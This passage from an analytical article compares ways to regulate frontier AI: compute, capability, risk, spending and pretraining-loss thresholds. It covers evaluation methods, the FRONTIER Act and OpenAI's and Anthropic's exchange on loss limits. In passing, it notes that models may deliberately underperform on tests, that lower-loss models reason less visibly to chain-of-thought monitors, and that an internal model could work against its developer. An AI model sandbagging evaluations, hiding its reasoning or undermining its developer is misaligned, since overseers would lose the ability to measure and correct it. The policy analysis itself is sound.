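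This is good evidence that a two-stage system is practical, but weaker evidence for a threshold based on raw compute. Anthropic estimated effective compute from how well a model performed, so its first stage was already a light capability test. The company also said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question.

Anthropic no longer uses this trigger. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, instead commits the company to publishing a risk report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. A separate 30-day deadline applies to models used only inside the company, if they could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds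 than earlier models.

The new policy still reserves extra analysis for models that represent a large step forward, but it relies on a calendar and the company's own judgement instead of the fourfold figure. The company can now take account of improvements that effective compute misses, but its judgement is harder for outsiders to dispute because the policy attaches no number to "significantly". This matters beyond one company because *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes company frameworks like this one as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. GovAI is the British research organisation where Heim and Koessler wrote their paper.

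### Whether a poor measure can be a good filter

Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models may be as dangerous as large ones, also applies to using compute as a first filter. But Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter can measure risk poorly as long as it selects a group of models in which dangerous ones are much more common than elsewhere. Later tests can then clear the harmless ones. Even the second version of the invented example meets this standard. A regulator who chose 25 of the 500 models at random would find, on average, 0.5 models that deserved scrutiny, compared with the five found by the compute threshold.

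This answer works well for false alarms, which lead to little more than an unnecessary evaluation. It works much less well for models the filter misses, because the second stage never examines them. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other laws to deal with dangerous models trained with little compute, and they suggest combining compute with capability evaluations or user numbers if scaling laws stop holding. They expected any such change to be gradual. Two years later, some of Anthropic's leading models already fall below the American thresholds.

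Transformer proposes two fixes. The first is to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model, as well as for pretraining. The second is to have the law also cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The article admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". The second fix requires knowing how capable the models below the threshold are, which takes some of the testing that the filter was supposed to avoid.

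## The case for measuring capability directly

A regulator has to find out what models can do in order to catch capable ones that took little compute to train. Advocates of capability thresholds would base the law on what models can do from the start. A developer would owe extra duties if its model could, for example, guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

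Capability is closer to harm than compute is. Heim and Koessler describe a chain from compute to risk with three links, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. A capability test depends only on the last link. That link is loose, but a compute threshold depends on it too, along with the other two.

Direct testing also catches small but very capable models, such as the 2026 Claude models that fall below the American thresholds. Counting reinforcement learning, as California does and Transformer recommends, does not lift these models over the thresholds, because Anthropic's compute figure for them already includes it, as the forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. A capability rule would also exempt a large model that turned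 out to be mediocre or harmless, whereas SB 53 does not.

Testers can examine the finished product, so their results reflect post-training and tools as well as pretraining. Giving a model a web browser and a computer to run code on adds little or no training compute, but it can turn a model that explains how to attack a network into one that carries out the attack.

A capability threshold also keeps its meaning when training takes less compute. A fixed compute threshold misses more models as methods improve, while "able to help an amateur make a known pathogen" describes the same danger however much compute the model used. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, recommends covering large developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous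 models falls.

Capability thresholds do need revision for other reasons. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to better match the threat the company was worried about.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold and give each a different function.

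| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act | Initial filter for scrutiny and early precautions such as security |
| Capability | What a model can do | Can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Key trigger for further safeguards, including a pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | In US aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Ideal basis for decisions, but immature; for now, mainly a guide to setting capability thresholds |

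In theory, Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds, which directly set how much harm society will accept and can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and epidemics. In practice, estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model, and a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Capability is a better guide to risk than compute, and testers can evaluate it more reliably than risk itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define acceptable risk first, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when choosing safeguards.

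Translating an acceptable level of risk into a capability threshold requires a risk model, which maps the steps from an ability to a harm. In a hypothetical example, 100 people with basic technical training try to make a catastrophic weapon each year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The chance that someone succeeds each year is then about 1 in 10,000. If society will accept 1 in 1,000, the threshold is the point where a model makes each person ten times more likely to succeed. If only ten people try, a model could improve their chances a hundredfold before the risk reached the limit. If 1,000 people try, the risk is already at the limit, and any model that helped them would push it over.

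The answer depends heavily on the number of people trying, which nobody knows well. Setting the limit in advance still helps, because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and much less how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict.

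### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research, while the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy tests knowledge that might be useful to someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Benchmarks are quick to run but often give an incomplete picture, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A model may know the textbook answer and still be unable to help someone work out why a cell culture died.

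In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and try to get dangerous help from it. A virologist can recognise advice that sounds right but would fail in a laboratory, a flaw that automatic scoring may miss. The results depend partly on the specialist's judgement, so they are harder to compare between models than automatic scores are.

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers give novices a safe task that resembles part of a real attack, and let only some of them use the model. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed using only internet searches, and 15 of 50 succeed using both searches and the model. The model has raised the success rate from 10% to 30%. Such a trial comes closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know about misuse, but it takes far longer than a benchmark.

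Agent tasks test how far a model can get by itself when given a goal and some tools. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It tested the model on an open-ended research project and on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's assessment rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR later tested the next version and called it a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable results, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

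All four depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and some models may underperform deliberately. Tests also become less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

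The main objection to testing every model was cost, which developers can already limit. The Frontier Model Forum describes how they can begin with a relative assessment, which compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe. If the new model is consistently weaker, they can usually stop there. Otherwise, they can check for particular skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as help with laboratory work, and run a full simulation of an attack only if no bottleneck remains. A law could use the same sequence without any reference to compute, although someone would have to run the cheap first comparison on every model.

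### One threshold, from threat to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A separate, higher threshold covers new weapons.

In the threat model behind it, a person or small group with roughly an undergraduate science education might get help from Anthropic's own products or a stolen copy of the model.

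For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports several tests of this ability: uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, and tests of whether the model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. The tests cover different parts of the threat, since an attacker would need materials as well as knowledge.

The pass mark is much less definite. The policy sets no score or success rate for the weapons thresholds, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Staff judge from the results. In 2025 they could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold then in force, so the company applied its stricter safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" step (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). By September 2026 Anthropic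 had reached a firmer judgement, concluding that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

When a model crosses the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic applies a set of safeguards. It uses classifiers (automated filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges) and exempts some trusted users from them. It also pays outsiders to find ways around its defences, monitors for threats and protects the model against theft. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that using or stealing their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

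These safeguards can differ between users of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both products took the same compute to train, so a compute threshold could not distinguish between them.

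The tests can also distinguish between models from the same developer. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the company's leading models, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

Some capability thresholds include numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute would grow about 81-fold in that year instead of ninefold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling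 due to AI and describes the model as far from replacing the company's researchers.

This threshold is easier to dispute than the one for weapons because it uses numbers, but only people with access to the company's records can check the result. The second condition also concerns the pace of research, not what a particular model can do in a test. "Significantly help" is a workable standard for a company applying its own policy. A statute would probably need more precise wording, because a developer facing a fine could argue about what "significantly" means.

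### Capability as a single number

A regulator with hundreds of models to sort might prefer a single score for each. No single benchmark can provide one for long, because weak models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all get nearly full marks on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, using a method developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

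The method places models and benchmarks on the same scale:

score(m, b) = σ(αᵦ × (Cₘ − Dᵦ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Cₘ is the capability of model m and Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b. The S-shaped function σ turns the difference between them into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope αᵦ determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

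The table below uses Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for three OpenAI models and two invented benchmarks, which have difficulties of 2.0 and 3.0 and a slope of 4. "High" means the model was set to reason at length.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score, easier benchmark | Predicted score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 28% | 1% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
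| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |

For GPT-4o on the easier benchmark, the calculation is 4 × (1.77 − 2.0) = −0.92, which σ converts to 28%. The easier benchmark separates all three models clearly, but GPT-4o and o1 both score close to zero on the harder one. If a new model scored 50% on the harder benchmark, its capability would be 3.0, and the formula would predict a score of 98% on the easier one without anyone running it.

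Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both using the WinoGrande benchmark. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154 on that scale, with an interval of roughly 152 to 158, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

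An index like this would let a regulator compare models without knowing how much compute they used. On the original scale, o1-mini (high), a small reasoning model, scores 2.16, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at its release. A compute threshold could easily have covered GPT-4.5 but not o1-mini.

The index could also help with the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. Suppose the Commission covered every model scoring within 0.2 of the leader. With GPT-5 (high) in the lead, the rule would include o3 (high), Grok 4 and o4-mini (high), and exclude o3-mini (high), which scores 2.29. The cutoff would rise automatically as the leader improved. But the rule would then drop older models that were still just as dangerous, for example in helping someone make a weapon.

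A third use is to detect when AI progress speeds up. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so a regulator would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Anthropic uses its own version of the index to track progress under its scaling policy, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

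A regulator cannot use the index to determine whether a model is dangerous in a particular way. Two models with the same score can have quite different skills, and one might be much better at virology. Claude models, for example, did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. The benchmarks behind the index also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A legislator could not work out from a score of 3.0 whether a model can help make a pathogen, and would still need the uplift trials and red-teaming.

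The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles the weight the method gives its questions, even though the models haven't changed. A regulator could choose benchmarks closer to the dangers it cares about, but it would need results from enough models on each one to connect them.

The index is therefore suited to choosing which models to examine first, the role Heim and Koessler gave to compute. The choice would then be based on evidence of ability, but it could be made only after training and only for models that can take the tests. ESM3, the protein model that exceeded Executive Order 14110's biological threshold, could not answer most of the questions, so it would not get a meaningful score.

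## The case for regulating the developer instead of the model

A regulator has to decide what counts as one model before it can apply a compute or capability threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the developer instead of the model in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under their proposal, a developer would come under the law once it spends enough on advanced AI. The law would then govern how the developer trains, tests, protects and uses all its models.

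The proposal's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing broadly trained models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, or better. A bank that spent billions on fraud detection would not be covered. Because planned spending counts, duties can start before a company's first large training run. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a law could count spending on compute alone or combine several tests.

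Policymakers may have had particular companies in mind when they set compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball described the basic aim of Executive Order 14110 as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the federal government about their plans. On that reading, the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was an indirect way to single out those four companies.

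### Risks that do not belong to one model

Large developers routinely fine-tune old models, combine them, and use large ones to train small ones. Epoch AI, in a post written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, gives the example of Meta's smaller Llama 4 models, which Meta distilled from a larger one called Behemoth. Much of what a distilled model learns depends on compute spent on the larger model, but a count for the smaller model usually leaves that compute out. The post suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid such problems of definition.

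Ball and Ramakrishnan list other problems with a compute threshold. It is unclear whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. A model above the threshold might also produce a better design, which the developer then uses to train a model below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay below the threshold.

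An entity-based rule can avoid most of this by dropping the idea of a "new model". The company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2026, when it replaced the fourfold trigger in its voluntary policy with a risk report every three to six months.

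Some dangers come from the developer's conduct more than from any model. A foreign government might steal an important training method and use it to build powerful models of its own, or an employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behaviour. Testing models separately could also miss dangers that arise when they work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology working with a much weaker model that has such knowledge.

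Rules that apply at release would also come too late to prevent harm from internal use. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, write the next model's training code or watch for intruders. If that model worked against its developer's intentions, it could compromise the systems it was helping to build or guard.

The paper's main precedent is finance. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a maker's later actions do not usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a sound product risky overnight, so much of American financial regulation applies to institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Newsom's request, cites the extra scrutiny that US banks face once they hold $250 billion in assets. Lawfare describes a proposal that borrows more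 from finance, an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, and reports that the executive branch is considering such a body.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a problem with using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation. If finding such a capability would bring new duties, a developer has an incentive not to look for it. A spending test covers the company whatever it finds, which weakens that incentive, though the company may still want to avoid results that would require expensive safeguards.

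### Money as the measure

Like a compute threshold, a spending test relies on an input that outsiders can check, but the regulator has to infer less from it. Under a compute threshold, the regulator uses training compute to judge how capable one model is, and that judgement gets worse as training methods improve. A spending test only has to identify companies that are probably working at the frontier. Once a company is covered, the law can require capability tests of its models, including small ones.

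Company-wide spending also includes work that a count for one model leaves out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These estimates are rough and cover only three companies, but at each one most of the spending went to work other than final runs.

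A regulator could start with the accounts that companies already keep and outside auditors check. Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' research spending from documents those companies filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Z.ai's figure, though, included computing services it bought from others but not hardware it owned. Anthropic was then a private company, so Epoch AI had to rely on press reports, which put the company's spending on training at $4.1 billion in 2025. A regulator could demand the figures, but it would still need a definition of AI research that accountants could apply.

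The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would count money paid or incurred for AI development however the company books it. Suppose a developer buys $900 million of chips for training and spreads the cost over five years. Its accounts would show a $180 million expense each year, but the bill would count the full $900 million at once.

The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just below the threshold could cross it by hiring more safety testers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends not counting work done only to reduce risks to society. This would remove the disincentive to hire testers but give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

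California uses revenue for its upper tier. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but it is a weaker indicator of whether a company is near the frontier, because a developer can train a very capable model before selling anything.

### Three test cases

A $1 billion test would probably miss a small firm that trains a very capable model cheaply. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over roughly a year, and Z.ai $216 million. Small firms can save money by learning from larger ones. The same article cites Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Small firms can also invent better methods, as Epoch AI says DeepSeek has done because it was short of compute.

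*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", mainly because of DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and argue that the leading companies would still need separate oversight because the newest risks would arise there. That is a good reason to regulate the leading companies, but regulating them would not address the risk from a small firm that has already caught up with a dangerous capability.

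The second case is a rich company with no frontier model. A revenue test alone would cover supermarkets and oil companies, and the California report warns that developer-level thresholds can cover large firms that are only trying out AI. Counting all spending on AI compute would be better, but still too broad. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and many other buyers of chips are not training frontier models. Some buyers rent out their chips, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google, so the law would have to count the user's spending instead of the owner's. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of covered research excludes most of these companies. It would include a company that spent $1 billion trying to build a frontier model and failed, but reporting would cost that company little compared with the research.

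A spending test does best in the third case, a lab that keeps its strongest model for its own use. The lab has paid for the research whether or not it releases anything, so the test covers it from the start. A revenue test could miss it. The law must still require labs to report on internal use, because a company that reports only on its products could satisfy a regulator without mentioning its strongest model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing AI systems.

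### Objections to a spending test

Spending is also a proxy, and a threshold based on it favours efficient companies over wasteful ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that laws often use proxies, and that a company-level threshold should need less updating because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. The leading companies may stay fairly constant, but their budgets are changing quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If spending in the rest of the industry grows at anything like that rate, a fixed $1 billion threshold will soon cover companies well behind the frontier.

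A company might also divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them reaches the threshold. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking rules account for common control, for example, and labour law can treat several firms as one enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

The FRONTIER Act adds together the spending of a developer and its affiliates, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". A literal reading might exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could easily fix it. Partnerships between independent companies are harder to cover because neither company controls the other.

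Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may earn very little from them. A revenue test therefore works least well for these models, which developers cannot withdraw after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger ignores revenue, but it would still miss an open-weight developer that spent less than $1 billion a year.

### Requiring a model test and a company test

A law can also require both tests, as California's does for its fuller duties. The FRONTIER Act also requires both, but it uses research spending as well as revenue, each totaled over the previous 36 months.

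| Tier | Model test | Company test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None | Transparency reports on deployed models; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Same | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published risk framework, yearly audit, reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
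| Very large frontier developer | Same | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties in these areas, and it is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September 2026.

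Requiring both tests keeps the heavier duties away from rich companies that have trained no large model, and from start-ups that pass 10²⁶ operations once computing gets cheaper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that small start-ups unable to manage even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product. A company test would also partly answer investor David Sacks's objection to a different draft bill, reportedly written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of that bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".

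The drawback is that a developer can avoid some or all of the duties by failing either test. A lab could spend $20 billion on research and stay outside the FRONTIER Act entirely if each of its models took less than 10²⁶ operations. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that, though its strongest ones may have taken more. A lab with a large internal model and almost no revenue would avoid the fuller duties. Even for a company that meets both tests, the required risk framework has to cover only its frontier models, so the Act still relies on the boundary that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

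Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a different combination, in which training one model above the threshold would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. A statute could also cover any company that met either test. That would include the lab with $20 billion in research spending and no model above 10²⁶ operations, but it would also cover more companies that pose little risk. It would still miss the small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply, unless the regulator could also designate a developer based on what its model can do.

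## The case for limits on pretraining loss

Compute and spending both measure what a developer puts into a model, so a firm that finds a more efficient way to train can stay below either threshold. Pretraining loss measures how badly the pretrained model predicts unseen text. Suppose a developer finds a method that needs half as much compute to reach the same loss. If it uses the method to save money, its operation count halves and the loss stays the same. If it uses as much compute as before to train on a larger scale, the loss falls, an improvement that a limit on compute would miss but a limit on loss would capture.

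Loss is still only an indirect measure of capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with figures that show how much of a model's ability can go unmeasured by loss.

### Log-perplexity

OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, which average 1.00. The perplexity is e raised to the average loss, or about 2.7.

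OpenAI's published curve starts at almost the same value. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
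| Window where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 |

The last column gives the space a text would take up if compressed with the model. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes to store, which is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. In the window at the bottom of the table, a text would take about one bit per token, so predicting each token would be about as uncertain as predicting a coin toss.

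These losses are much lower than the 3.0 in the earlier example of a one-in-twenty guess. OpenAI measures them on code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used internal code that it keeps out of training. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a recorded discussion, call the company's codebase their best test of this kind because they know it is not on the public internet. A model trained on the test text could score well because it had memorized it.

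### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's conclusion that a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence, regardless of how much of the research AI systems eventually do themselves. Pachocki's reason is that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet.

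A limit on pretraining loss has an advantage over capability thresholds because it doesn't require anyone to identify specific dangers in advance. Before a company can set a threshold for helping amateurs make pathogens, for example, someone has to think of that danger and design a test for it. A limit on loss rests on the cruder expectation that a model much better at prediction will be able to do things that earlier models could not.

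Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models. He wants them to have outsiders or colleagues challenge each model's safety case (the written argument that it is safe enough to use) by the time anyone first uses the model. He also proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and later limits would work the same way.

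His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Loss is a sensible measure to tie to that milestone because these monitors have less to read as loss falls. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without writing down their reasoning.

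Pachocki concedes four difficulties with limiting pretraining loss. Scores are hard to compare across companies. Loss is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, so a regulator cannot tell from a value of 0.70 whether a model can break into a bank. It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows the floor below which loss cannot fall. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, lists these difficulties and adds others.

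It is hard to say how big an improvement in loss is without knowing the floor. Suppose a developer lowers its loss from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.60, the developer has removed 44% of the removable error, but if the floor is 0.20, only about 13%. So the same limit on loss could fall near the end of what pretraining can achieve, or quite early.

### The break in OpenAI's curve

How soon a limit would take effect depends on how fast loss is falling. In their analysis with Tom Cunningham for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the scores of the 13 models on OpenAI's chart, leaving out an unreleased internal model. All the models were scored on the same held-out code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than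 five months at the later one.

The later rate rests on less than a year of data and may not last. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years before a model known as Spud arrived around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve steepened because OpenAI was catching up, helped by computing power it had not yet put to full use. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but favors it unless someone offers a better one.

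Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out. Another worry is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov found little sign of this among open-weight models, whose losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection were strongly correlated.

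A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not seem to mean a sevenfold acceleration in capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR published a note in December on why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while two capability indices, one of them Epoch's, do not. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas many of the tests behind an index let a model write at length before it answers. METR offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

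### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports:

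| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

Loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 clearly had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed two stronger models.

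The table also contains some support for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without first reasoning at length, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores ten points higher. The models o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason through reinforcement learning, don't fit this pattern. All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, when pretraining at OpenAI had nearly stalled. Mowshowitz sees it improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Loss may have been a better guide to progress in 2026 than in the years these examples come from.

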